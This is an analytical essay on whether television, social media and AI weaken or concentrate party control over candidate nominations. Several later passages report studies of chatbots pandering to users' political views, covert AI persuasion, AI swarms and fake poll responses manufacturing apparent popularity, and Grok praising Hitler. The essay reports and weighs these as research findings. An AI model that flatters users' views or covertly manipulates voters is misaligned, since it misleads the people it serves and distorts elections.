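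Television helped a political outsider in Italy. Silvio Berlusconi owned Mediaset, a network of private channels that showed almost nothing but entertainment in its early years, and entered politics in 1994 with a new party, Forza Italia. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), by Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, compares towns that could receive Mediaset before 1985 with similar towns that got the signal later, largely because of where the transmitters stood. Towns with early access gave Forza Italia about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, and the gap lasted through five elections. The effect came from the heaviest viewers, the very young and the old. People who had watched the channels as children also did worse as adults on literacy and numeracy tests, which the three economists take as a sign that light entertainment left them more open to simple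 political messages.

One point is a real effect from programmes with no political content, but it is a small part of the 21 percent of the vote that Forza Italia won. Corruption trials had destroyed the parties that had governed Italy since the war, and Berlusconi filled the space they left. The study also cannot measure how much his channels' advertising and news helped him in 1994, because by then they reached nearly the whole country.

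### Social media and money

Social media lets candidates reach an audience without a broadcaster, and its clearest measured effect is on fundraising. Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2020), in *Social Media and Political Contributions*, followed 1,834 politicians who opened Twitter accounts between 2009 and 2014 while running for Congress. They measured how donations below $1,000 changed between the weeks just before and just after each account opened, and compared states where many people used Twitter with states where few did. Other campaign events that month should have affected both groups of states about equally.

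Opening a Twitter account raised donations by 0.7 to 2 percent more in high-use states than in low-use ones. The difference was 1 to 3.1 percent for candidates who had never been elected to Congress and close to zero for experienced politicians. The money came from new donors, mostly in the candidate's own state, and candidates who already had a Facebook page gained little. Gains were larger when tweets attacked the establishment or linked to further information. The researchers found no jump in candidates' spending, television advertising or press coverage in the same weeks.

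The effect is small, and an appendix to *Social Media and Political Contributions* shows that it was weaker and not statistically significant for Republicans. The study still has one of the strongest designs in this field, and it bears on gatekeeping because it concerns money that reaches newcomers without passing through party donors. But newcomers are not necessarily outsiders, since party committees also recruit people who have never held office, and those recruits open Twitter accounts too.

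The advantage for newcomers may not have lasted. *The Returns to Viral Media* (Böken, Draca and colleagues, 2025) matched more than 1.1 million tweets to the daily donations below $1,000 received by 501 sitting members of Congress from January 2019 to October 2020, by which time every member was on Twitter. Only the highest levels of attention raised donations. On days when a member's likes were in the top tenth, the chance of receiving any donation rose by 0.6 percentage points, and the amount given rose by about 5 percent. Below the 80th percentile, likes made no difference. By a rough calculation, the five members who got the most attention raised 10 to 25 percent more over the election cycle than members outside the top 50.

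Attention also seems to be limited. If two members shared a fifth of their followers and one went viral, the other was less likely to do so that day. Members who frequently went viral tended to be more extreme, although on average a more extreme position did not bring in more money per like. The study covers only sitting members of Congress, so it doesn't show how an unknown challenger would do. But a system in which a few people collect most of the gains helps the typical outsider little. It does give a few members a source of money that no party leader can cut off. A mention on cable news or in the New York Times raised donations by about as much as a viral day, and these mentions went to different members.

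Small donors matter to party control because they give without anyone in the party asking them. In the data that Böken and colleagues used, donations below $1,000 accounted for 37 percent of the money from individuals and 94 percent of the donors. Online platforms such as ActBlue and WinRed pass the money on to candidates anywhere in the country. Böken and colleagues' findings partly support what Albert and La Raja say about online fundraising, since attention does bring in money and the candidates who gain the most are often extreme.

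### Social media and votes

Trump has credited social media with his political career, telling CBS News that he "would not be here without social media". *How Twitter takes votes away from Trump but not from Republicans* (2020) contrasts this remark with research by three economists, who found that Twitter reduced his vote. The economists, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, later published the research in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (2024).

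They needed counties that had more Twitter users for reasons unconnected with politics, so they used Twitter's heavy advertising at South by Southwest, a music and technology festival in Austin, Texas, in March 2007. Counties where people joined Twitter during the festival and followed the festival's account had more users for years afterwards, while counties whose festival followers had joined earlier did not. The number of people who joined that month was unrelated to how a county had voted in presidential elections back to 1924, which suggests that the comparison is fair.

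In about 3,000 counties, a 10 percent increase in Twitter users lowered Trump's share of the vote by 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. The effect came from independents and moderates. The economists found no significant effect on earlier presidential elections or on House and Senate races, including those held on the same day. They suggest that Trump's own tweets may have put off moderate voters, and that the platform's political content, which was mostly hostile to him, may also have contributed. Tweets about Trump were 70 percent more likely to lean Democratic than Republican.

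Their results for the 2016 Republican primaries matter more for gatekeeping, because voters there were choosing between Republicans. Trump did worse where more people used Twitter, by about 0.4 points for each 10 percent increase in users. John Kasich, the most moderate of the main candidates, did slightly better. In the 2020 Democratic primaries, Twitter use helped Bernie Sanders, another candidate party leaders did not want. Whether Twitter helped an outsider seems to have depended on who its users were and what they saw there.

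The study compares counties with more and fewer Twitter users, so it cannot detect effects that Twitter had on the whole country at once. Television and newspapers reported Trump's tweets to people who had never opened the app, and the comparison would miss any help this coverage gave him everywhere. Twitter may therefore have reduced Trump's vote among its users while helping him win the attention of everyone else.

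In Britain, where local parties still choose their candidates, *Does Campaigning on Social Media Make a Difference?* (2017) examined how much candidates tweeted during the 2015 and 2017 general elections. Candidates who tweeted ten times as much won about one percentage point more of the vote. The difference was just over half a point when the researchers compared changes in each candidate's tweeting and vote share between the two elections. Candidates who tweet more may also campaign harder in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller.

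In Florida's 2026 Democratic Senate primary, the state representative Angie Nixon beat Alexander Vindman, a retired army officer with a $16 million campaign fund. Nixon had raised less than $1 million and spent $50,000 on digital advertising, but she had hundreds of thousands of social media followers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can followers become voters?*. Her following may have made up for the money. But she was also a sitting legislator with a record and supporters in the state, and a single race cannot show how much each of these advantages mattered.

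### Georgescu in Romania

Călin Georgescu is the outsider whose rise people most often attribute to social media. He ran for president of Romania in November 2024 as an independent, and polls gave him little chance until shortly before the vote. Videos promoting him spread widely on TikTok, and he led the first round with about 23 percent. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared campaign funding and the opaque use of digital technology and artificial intelligence in the campaign. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won it in May 2025.

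Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, reported that prosecutors accuse the businessman Bogdan Peșchir of putting millions of euros into promoting Georgescu on TikTok. Georgescu had declared that he spent nothing on his campaign. Prosecutors also allege that a campaign meant for Nicolae Ciucă, the candidate of the established National Liberal Party, ended up promoting Georgescu. In October 2026 they sent Peșchir to trial on 874 counts of bribing voters, according to Ilie (2026), in *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu*.

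In August 2026, Romania's highest court allowed a separate trial of Georgescu to go ahead (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*), and it opened in September (Mediafax, 2026, *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins*). Prosecutors say that he and Potra, who leads a group of mercenaries, discussed turning protests violent after the election was annulled, so the case has nothing to do with why people voted for him.

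If a court upholds the accusations against Peșchir, that would show that someone paid a great deal to make Georgescu look spontaneously popular, but not how many votes the videos won. Some Romanians wanted to punish the two parties that had governed together since 2021, and voting for Georgescu was one way to do so. Nobody can know how the vote would have gone without the TikTok campaign, so the claim that TikTok caused his success is still a hypothesis, although it is better supported than it was in 2024.

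### Telling the media apart from the rules

The media weakened party control over some gatekeeping tasks more than others. Parties used to supply most of a candidate's contact with voters, but broadcast television took over much of that role for members of Congress. News organisations came to share the job of judging who could win, at least in presidential races. Partisan cable channels now compete with party leaders to give primary voters cues. Social media has weakened party control over money, and the evidence for this effect is the most direct, though the average gains are small. No medium can take away a party's control of the ballot line, but primary laws did so in the United States.

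Timing helps separate the effects of media from those of party rules. Nearly every American could watch television by the end of the 1950s, yet Democratic leaders kept control of the presidential nomination until the rules changed after 1968. The new rules had changed little by the time the leaders' control weakened after 2000, so cable news and the internet are obvious candidates to explain the later decline.

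Easier online fundraising, richer outside groups and polarisation could each help to explain why House primaries have become more crowded. Super PACs appeared in 2010, and by then the parties' voters had been moving apart for decades. No study described here can show how much each factor contributed.

Other democracies have the same media but choose candidates under different rules. Berlusconi had to found a party and Georgescu had to run without one, because neither could take over an existing party through an open primary. Albert and La Raja point out that populist insurgents in many countries start new parties, whereas in the United States they can capture one of the two major parties from within.

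## The case that AI will weaken party control further

Television and social media gave outsiders an audience, but a candidate without party backing still had to find staff, researchers, advert makers and volunteers. People who expect AI to weaken parties further think it will do the work of all these people at very little cost. Mark Meckler, president of the conservative group Convention of States Action, makes a strong version of this prediction in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections*. He says a skilled user can make a network-quality commercial in a couple of hours, and he expects "a wave of candidates without big funding winning primaries".

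Adam Brandon, a senior adviser at the Independent Center, wants to bypass the parties. The nonprofit planned to use AI to find independent candidates for the House in 2026 and help them win. "Without AI, what we're trying to do would be impossible," he says in NPR's *An independent effort says AI is the secret to topple two-party power* (2025). The most detailed version of the argument is in *There's An Opportunity Here*, where Barkhuff lists "party institutions" among the groups that monopolised professional politics because only they could afford it. Barkhuff is chief executive of Civly, a company that works in this field, so he has a commercial interest in being right.

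Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, don't sell campaign products, and they partly agree. In *Democracy 2.0*, a summary of their 2025 book *Rewiring Democracy* for Next Big Idea Club, they write that AI gives upstart and local candidates skills that only well-funded campaigns used to have. They also expect elites to use AI to concentrate power.

The argument is most convincing when it concerns who enters a race. Party insiders can discourage people from running by pointing out how hard it is to campaign without the party network's donors, staff and consultants. If software can do a good share of that work, the warning becomes less persuasive and more people run, even if AI changes no voter's mind. Each extra candidate would also split the vote further, so a smaller faction could win.

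### Which tasks AI could take over

A gatekeeping task is more exposed to AI the better AI already does the work and the less a candidate needs other people to cooperate. By these criteria, staff work is the most exposed, followed by making adverts, talking to voters, recruiting candidates, showing signs of support and supplying endorsements. Vetting, building agreement among factions and controlling the ballot line are the least exposed.

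Staff work comes first because a campaign can hand it to software without anyone's permission. Barkhuff says AI can track legal filing deadlines and contribution limits, search an opponent's speeches, lawsuits and old interviews, and find likely donors and write to them. It can also do much of the ballot chasing, which means finding supporters who have not returned their absentee ballots and reminding them until they do. He expects software and a few supervisors to replace hundreds of paid workers.

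The measured savings are smaller. Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with technology, says AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising messages in 2024 by a third, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the savings are probably larger in 2026. Even a one-third cut matters more to a candidate with two staff members than to one with forty.

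Adverts rank second because they have become cheap to make but are still expensive to show. Semafor reports that a supporter of Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star running for mayor of Los Angeles, began making AI videos about him, and within nine days they were all over conservative social media. Pratt was already famous, which helps videos spread. Less famous candidates have to pay to have theirs shown. Barkhuff estimates that a typical congressional campaign costs $3 million to $5 million and spends 70 percent of that on making and placing adverts. Meckler replies that AI can also place adverts on social media, and that consultants will lose their usual 15 percent fee for buying airtime. On a $4 million campaign, that fee would be at most about $420,000. Saving it would help, but the campaign would still have to pay the television station or platform the other 85 percent.

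Parties and their allies have long supplied volunteers to phone voters and knock on doors. AI can now hold these conversations instead. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos sells AI texting to campaigns, calls it "the greatest volunteer you've ever had" in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. It answers within 30 seconds, in any language. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found in experiments that AI can also argue well.

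Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe another route in *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, where a supporter could ask an AI assistant to write to a hundred friends, drawing on years of emails with each. This would give an outsider something like a party's network of neighbours, although they point out that nobody's vote changes if one assistant is only writing to another. Conversation ranks third because it needs a voter who is willing to reply.

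Brandon's project has gone furthest in recruitment. The Independent Center's tool looks for districts with low turnout and many independent and young voters, and it picked out 40. KWBU (2025) quotes Brandon saying that some were places he "didn't think were in play". The staff then describe the candidate they want, and the software searches LinkedIn and local news for people whose careers and volunteering match. In one case it suggested that a recruit run in a neighboring district 30 minutes away, and the recruit agreed.

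This replaces only part of a party recruiter's job. Someone still has to persuade the person to run, and a search tool can't persuade other potential candidates to stay out. The Center also does some gatekeeping. Brett Loyd, who runs its polling, says in Campaigns & Elections' *Can AI Help Independents Win?* that it is looking for candidates in the middle, not people like Bernie Sanders. If the project works, a nonprofit with its own idea of a good candidate will have taken over some recruiting and vetting from party officials.

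AI could weaken the party's role in judging who can win. Donors and allies look at polls and online enthusiasm, and AI can fake both. The political scientist Sean Westwood found that between 10 and 52 fake AI responses would have been enough to change who led in seven major national polls late in the 2024 presidential race (Euronews, 2025). Each response would have cost about five cents. So few were needed because the race was nearly tied, and it would take more to invent a lead in a primary with a clear favourite. But many primaries have little public polling, so a single false result might go unchallenged.

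Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that groups of cooperating AI agents could enter online communities and make a view look far more popular than it is. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) still described wide use of fully autonomous networks of this kind as unproven. Faked popularity might even help party leaders, because if donors stop trusting polls and follower counts, they have more reason to trust a governor they know personally.

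Endorsements are harder to replace, because they matter only if voters trust the person who gives them. A chatbot could become a rival source of cues for voters who ask it about a primary. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026) found that chatbots relied heavily on local nonprofit newsrooms and public Facebook posts, which party leaders do not control. So far, though, Republican candidates act as if Trump's approval were irreplaceable. In Axios' *Trump didn't endorse them, but they're acting like he did* (2026), party operatives worry that voters will back candidates who only appear to have his support. AI makes that impression easier to create. It can also amplify a real endorsement. Jesse Jackson Jr. used an AI voice to promote Bobby Rush's support in a 2026 Illinois primary, though he lost. Caldwell's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking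 Over Political Campaigns* (2026) describes such uses.

The remaining tasks depend on authority, which software cannot give a candidate. Candidates can use AI to search their own past for scandals, but that does not help a party turn away someone unfit. Factions reach agreement when leaders make promises they can keep. Law governs the ballot line, and in the United States primary voters already control it.

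Where parties still control their ballot line, an outsider with AI tools has to run as an independent or start a new party. Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as an independent, and his AI avatar answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream. He came fifth out of 56 candidates. He then founded a party, Team Mirai, and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament.

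### Why primaries are the weak point

Campaigns seem to have more room to persuade when voters have no party label to go by. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, examined 49 field experiments on campaign mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and adverts, 40 from earlier research and nine of their own. In the earlier research, contact in the last two months before a general election moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. Their own experiments averaged zero. For ballot measures, which carry no party label, the average effect was 3.2 points.

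The average for primaries was higher still, at 4.5 points, but it is much less certain. It comes from only seven estimates, and its margin of error runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.4. One estimate, for in-person candidate visits, is an implausible 42 points. The most precise, from a mail experiment, is 1.4 points, which is a more sensible guide to what ordinary contact can do. All of this research predates AI campaigning.

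An effect of that size could decide a primary because so few people vote. If 50,000 people vote and a campaign reaches all of them, moving 1.4 percent of them (700 people) from one candidate to the other would change the margin by 1,400 votes. NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left* reports that Foushee, a sitting Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina, won her 2026 primary in a safe seat by about 1,200 votes.

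Schneier and Sanders therefore expect AI to make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats. They cite Jason Palmer, an almost unknown businessman who used AI avatars in his campaign and beat President Biden in American Samoa's 2024 Democratic contest. Fewer than a hundred people voted, so his win is weak evidence that avatars help candidates.

The evidence therefore supports Meckler's forecast more than Brandon's project. An independent skips the primary and runs against candidates with party labels in November, when voters are hardest to persuade. The Center seems to have lowered its goals accordingly. In late 2025 it hoped to run about ten candidates and win at least half of the races, but early in 2026 Brandon said two wins would be a success.

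In a Republican primary, however, a Trump endorsement can give voters much of the guidance that a party label gives them in November. The most vulnerable contest is probably a crowded primary for an open safe seat where no leading figure has endorsed a candidate.

### What has to be true

The argument depends on the assumption that outsiders lost because they lacked the resources that parties provide. Brandon says independents failed because "there's no infrastructure". But party loyalty explains at least as well why no new independent has won a House seat in 35 years. The assumption is more plausible in primaries, where voters choose within their own party. Even there, money has not reliably won nominations, as Eric Cantor and Alexander Vindman found. A fair test would compare outsiders who had plenty of money and staff before AI arrived with poorer outsiders who had similar records and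 reputations. If the well-funded outsiders did no better, resources were not the barrier, and making them cheaper will change little.

The argument also assumes that AI campaigns will reach voters, but early response rates are low. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a Democratic-aligned group sent AI texts to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, about 1 percent, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). In a primary with 50,000 voters, the same rate would produce 500 conversations. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political sells a similar service, reports that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, but only 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts, which is at most 2 percent of the people contacted.

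Adam Berinsky, a political scientist who helped run some of the best-known experiments on AI persuasion, calls this "the delivery problem" and says nobody has solved it, in comments for Thomas Edsall's New York Times column *Political Campaigns Have No Idea What's About to Hit Them* (2026). Campaigns could try to get around it by slipping the argument into a chatbot that people already use, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which covert persuasion of this kind barely moved opinion. If reply rates stay near 1 percent, or fall as more campaigns send AI texts, that would be strong evidence against the idea that AI can replace a party's volunteers, though it would not affect the savings on staff and adverts.

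Finally, outsiders must gain more from AI than their rivals and parties do. This is plausible, because a senator already has researchers and speechwriters. AI adds a little to their work, but it gives a first-time candidate research they would otherwise lack. However, established politicians and parties are using it too. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that the Republican committee for Senate races uses AI to make adverts, analyse data and find new small donors. The Democratic National Committee has been more cautious, and at the time of the report barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though not Google's Gemini. In the Texas Senate primary, the incumbent, John Cornyn, posted an AI video of a challenger, Wesley Hunt, as a show dog, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Wisconsin texts came from a group supporting a former Democratic legislator, who won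 easily.

Party committees can also feed these tools data that newcomers lack, such as years of voter records and lists of past donors. In *AI and the Party*, Yardimci-Geyikci, Correa and colleagues (2026) see AI pushing party organisations both towards central control and towards individual politicians, with uneven results.

Hassell's count of shared donors identifies the candidates a party network supports, so it can be used to test whether the network or outsiders gain more from AI. If the network's candidates keep winning contested primaries as often as they did before AI, even after outsiders have adopted the same tools, AI has not weakened the network's control over who wins. If more outsiders run but no more of them win, party leaders have lost some power to keep people out of the race but can still usually beat them.

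## The case that AI will put control in fewer hands

Other writers expect AI to concentrate control. A handful of companies build the leading models, and few organisations have the data or authority to get the most out of them. Three groups could gain influence: experts, whose opinions chatbots tend to repeat; party headquarters, which could run their parties more tightly; and the AI companies. Party gatekeeping would recover only if headquarters gained influence. AI companies would take over some of the parties' role, and more influential experts might not change nominations much.

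### Chatbots and expert opinion

The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay of March 2026, that social media took influence away from experts and established gatekeepers and that chatbots will give some of it back. He calls large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "a technocratising force" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Williams thinks social media helped populists by showing people how many others shared opinions that elites rejected and by making it easier to organise around them, not by brainwashing anyone. A chatbot does neither, since each user talks to it alone. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, he compares chatbots with the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago to gather facts and explain them to citizens.

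Williams builds on a distinction the journalist Dylan Matthews draws in *Pro-social media* between media that divide people's picture of the world and media that unify it. Matthews puts the printing press and social media in the first group and American network television in the second. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts, all of which relied heavily on official sources. Matthews is not nostalgic about this. In 1961 the head of CBS fired a reporter, Howard K. Smith, for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South.

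Chatbots lean towards expert opinion partly because of their training text. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* points out that newspapers and academic publishers supply a much larger share of that text than of the internet as a whole. Companies then train the models further to follow mainstream expert opinion and avoid fringe positions. A model gives users much the same answers unless they add instructions or context.

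In Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026), Eric Levitz adds that AI companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots careful about politics. Law firms will not pay for a model that gets case law wrong, and it is hard to build one that is careful at work but not about politics. He also thinks chatbots are well placed to change minds, because they answer every follow-up question patiently and people can concede a point in private without losing face.

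Levitz and Matthews both cite an episode from January 2026. An immigration agent in Minneapolis had shot and killed Renee Good in her car, and Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. A user of X, Musk's social network, asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, whether video of the shooting supported him, and Grok answered that it did not. Vox also describes a study of more than 1.6 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok or a rival, Perplexity. The two chatbots agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. When the researchers used Grok through its developer interface instead of on X, it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

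### Burn-Murdoch's data

The most widely shared data come from *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*. He used tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and social beliefs from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He found that every major chatbot moved people away from the most extreme positions. Grok drew conversations towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. The pattern held even when the chatbots knew the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than among the public.

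Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch used language models in place of real users, gave half of them views based on the survey, and let them talk politics with each chatbot. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as 80 percent the old opinion and 20 percent the chatbot's answer. On a scale from 0 to 10, a user at 10 who talked to a chatbot at 6 would end up at 9.2. This formula moves every user towards the chatbot, so it cannot show that conversations change minds. Rosen-Birch calls the 20 percent arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch cited a study of AI persuasion to justify it, but that study tested models instructed to persuade people, and its results do not support a general shift of that size.

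The results are still useful for showing where chatbots stand, though not how far the public would follow them. The chatbots' answers are closer to the centre than the views of people at either end of the political spectrum, and which way they lean differs by company.

Experiments with real people suggest that some would. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists about one of six policy questions. After three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, supporters of both parties moved towards the economists' view, though less so when they thought the model was politically biased. Here too, the researchers had told the model to argue for that view.

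*DeliberationBench* (2026) examined 4,088 conversations between people and six AI models and compared the results with earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens answer questions about an issue, study and discuss it, and then answer again. Of the people who talked to the models, 44 percent said their views on American political issues had changed. The changes in average opinion were related to those in the polls, but noise in both datasets makes the strength of the link hard to measure.

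### Users who steer the chatbot

Chatbots are also sycophantic, meaning they shift towards the views of the person they are talking to. *AI Pandering* used language models to simulate users with different politics, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with chatbots without stating their ideology. The chatbot moved towards the user's starting view in 60 to 90 percent of the conversations. Chatbots also recommended different news sources to users with different politics, and they pandered most to users with extreme views, whom Burn-Murdoch expects chatbots to moderate.

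These users were simulated too, so neither study shows what happens to real voters. Both findings could be right if a chatbot starts near the expert view and moves toward the user's view as it learns what that is. Matthews suspects that severe sycophancy affects a minority of users after long conversations, and that short questions without much context matter more for society. But *AI Pandering* found that the effect emerged quickly.

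Commercial pressure could push chatbots toward accuracy or toward agreeing with users. The law firms Levitz describes want accuracy, while many ordinary users seem to enjoy agreement. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' beliefs almost 50 percent more than other people did when judging the same situation. Users trusted and preferred these chatbots. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel expect the problem to grow as companies turn to advertising, because a free product earns money by holding people's attention. Levitz accepts that a company struggling to sell to businesses might take that route.

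### Why an expert view need not help party leaders

Even if Williams is right about public opinion, party leaders would not necessarily regain control of nominations. The studies measured opinions about policy, but candidates in a primary often agree on policy and differ in their record, fame or loyalty to a leader. A voter whose views on trade move a little closer to those of economists may still choose the same candidate.

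Party leaders may prefer the less moderate candidate. If chatbots had nudged Louisiana's Republican primary voters towards the centre in 2026, they would probably have helped Senator Bill Cassidy against the challenger Trump had recruited.

The comparison with social media also has a weakness. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) objects that Burn-Murdoch offers no evidence that social media is populist. Fujiwara and colleagues found that Trump did worse in the 2016 Republican primaries in places where more people used Twitter. If social media helped outsiders less than people assume, reversing its effects would also help party leaders less.

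Network television is another reason for doubt. The three networks still dominated the news when the nomination rules changed after 1968, and that shared source of news did not protect Democratic leaders' control over nominations. A chatbot that leans toward expert opinion might make some outsiders less appealing, especially those who rely on conspiracy theories, but this would help party leaders only when they also opposed those outsiders.

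### What party headquarters could gain

Party headquarters would gain more directly. In most democracies they have some authority over who may use the party's name. AI also makes their voter records more useful, because a small central staff can use them to write thousands of local messages that all follow the party line. Headquarters used to need the cooperation of local branches to do this.

In CAIS's *Rethinking Party Politics*, Yardimci-Geyikci and colleagues analyse these changes with a framework by the political scientists Richard Katz and Peter Mair, who divided a party into three "faces": the party in public office (its elected politicians), the party on the ground (its ordinary members) and the central office (its headquarters). The note sets out a research agenda and does not measure whether headquarters or individual politicians gain more from AI.

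One change it expects is automation, which could affect candidate selection indirectly. Leaders who need members to deliver leaflets and knock on doors have a reason to give them a say over candidates, and that reason weakens if software does part of the work. The same technology could help members, for example by summarising what thousands of them want, but whoever runs the tool would choose the questions. Nobody has yet shown that AI has taken influence over candidates away from a party's members.

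People still do much of the organising. In the 2026 state election in Tamil Nadu, India, AI helped parties that already had people organised to campaign online. They used it for targeted adverts and very local messages, but DT Next's *IT wings take on political combat in real time for 2026 polls* reports that digital campaigning relied mainly on each party's IT wing, a coordinated team of volunteers and professionals who tried to control the story and answer opponents quickly.

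### Vetting by machine

Vetting may be the gatekeeping job that AI strengthens most, because it involves reading far more than party staff have time for. Reform UK, the British party led by Nigel Farage, has struggled with it. Chapman (2024), in *Inside Reform UK's 'hardcore' vetting process as 50% of candidates rejected*, quotes a party insider who said the party had to find 4,000 candidates for the next county elections and was rejecting half of its applicants. Farage later said that the party had rejected hundreds of people, often because they swore repeatedly on social media. The campaign group Hope Not Hate still found offensive posts by 14 current candidates, according to BBC's *Reform UK criticised for candidates' offensive posts*. A year later, Arab News' *Reform UK candidates post Islamophobic content despite party boasting best vetting process* (2026) described a candidate who had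 called Islam an "evil death cult".

The JC's *How is Labour vetting new candidates* describes Labour staff in 2024 searching applicants' accounts for words such as "Zionist", which an official said people often use as an insult. Keyword searches miss offensive posts that use ordinary words and flag harmless posts. A language model could read every post and judge its meaning, though it would also make mistakes, and a rejected applicant might never learn why. Automated vetting would also let headquarters check thousands of local candidates whom it once left to branches, so power would move from branches to headquarters as well as back to the party. Labour's vetters were looking for the hard left as well as antisemitism. An AI vetting tool would strengthen whichever faction ran headquarters, as Hassell warned of stronger parties generally.

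The clearest case of a party using AI to assess would-be candidates is in South Korea, where the Democratic Party added AI interviews to its selection of candidates for governor and metropolitan mayor in 2022. Park's *Democratic Party to Conduct Metropolitan Governor Candidate Interviews Next Week* quotes a party spokesman saying that the new method used big data to identify regional issues and then tested how well candidates understood them. The party introduced the method only in part, and it is unclear how much the results counted toward selection.

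The smaller Reform Party, which has no connection with Farage's, moved its whole nomination process online for the local elections of June 2026. Breeze in Busan's *Youth Politics or Segmented Politics?* (2026) reports that a single system handled applications, review and evaluation, which the party presented as a way to end private lobbying. The party charged no nomination deposit, said a municipal council campaign could cost as little as 3 million won (roughly $2,000), and offered candidates an AI platform for accounting, pledges and strategy. It fielded 192 candidates, including 52 who had left the main conservative party.

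By the party's own count, 70.1 percent of its candidates had no criminal record, tax debt or problem with military service, the highest share among the major parties. Breeze in Busan replies that a clean record does not show that a candidate can read a budget or settle a zoning dispute. It is also unclear whether AI judged any applicant, since the party's description fits an ordinary online application system. But the case shows that a party can make it much cheaper to run for office and still decide who runs.

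Korean parties also give nominees AI tools. The Democratic Party's youth committee planned to give young candidates BlueMate, a program that answers questions about election law, tracks deadlines and produces campaign material. It was for candidates who had already secured a nomination, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling Party Develops AX Program "BlueMate" for Political Newcomers*. In the same elections, the Reform Party had an "AI Election Manager", which planned campaign routes and helped write pledges at the central party level. These tools make headquarters more useful to its nominees, but rejected applicants can buy similar help elsewhere.

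AI strengthens party headquarters most where parties already control who runs under their name. In the United States, a party committee could use AI to find recruits or to uncover a scandal before a rival did. But unlike a British or Korean party, the committee still could not turn away a candidate who met the legal requirements for the primary.

### AI companies as gatekeepers

AI companies could become gatekeepers without meaning to. When a voter asks a chatbot about a primary, the names and descriptions in the answer act as cues. The company influences the answer by choosing the training data and the sources the model can search, and by deciding whether the chatbot discusses candidates at all. Andrew Sorota and Josh Hendler made a broader version of this argument in *MIT Technology Review* in May 2026. StartupNiti's *AI could reshape US democracy via personal agents* summarises their argument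 that developers gain influence over public belief because their assistants will select, frame and present information with authority.

A few companies dominate this market. The Argument reports that about 900 million people use ChatGPT each week and that the cost of computing power keeps most rivals out. It also cites a study from early 2026 in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks to other websites by 38 percent. A voter who searches for a candidate and reads only the summary doesn't see the candidate's site or a local newspaper's account.

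Companies can change how their models talk about politics to some extent, but the results are hard to control. In 2025 xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims and to treat media viewpoints as biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company had to withdraw many of the changes. An analysis by *The New York Times* later found that Grok had moved to the right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions. Burn-Murdoch's results place Grok to the right of its rivals. A subtler change would attract less attention than Grok's did.

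*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* explains why such a change might reach few people. Few users ever raise any given political topic, and a chatbot that brings one up unprompted, as Grok once did, may annoy people into using it less. This limits a company that wants to push a candidate on everyone, but it does less to protect voters who ask about a primary themselves and may know nothing about the candidates beyond what the chatbot tells them.

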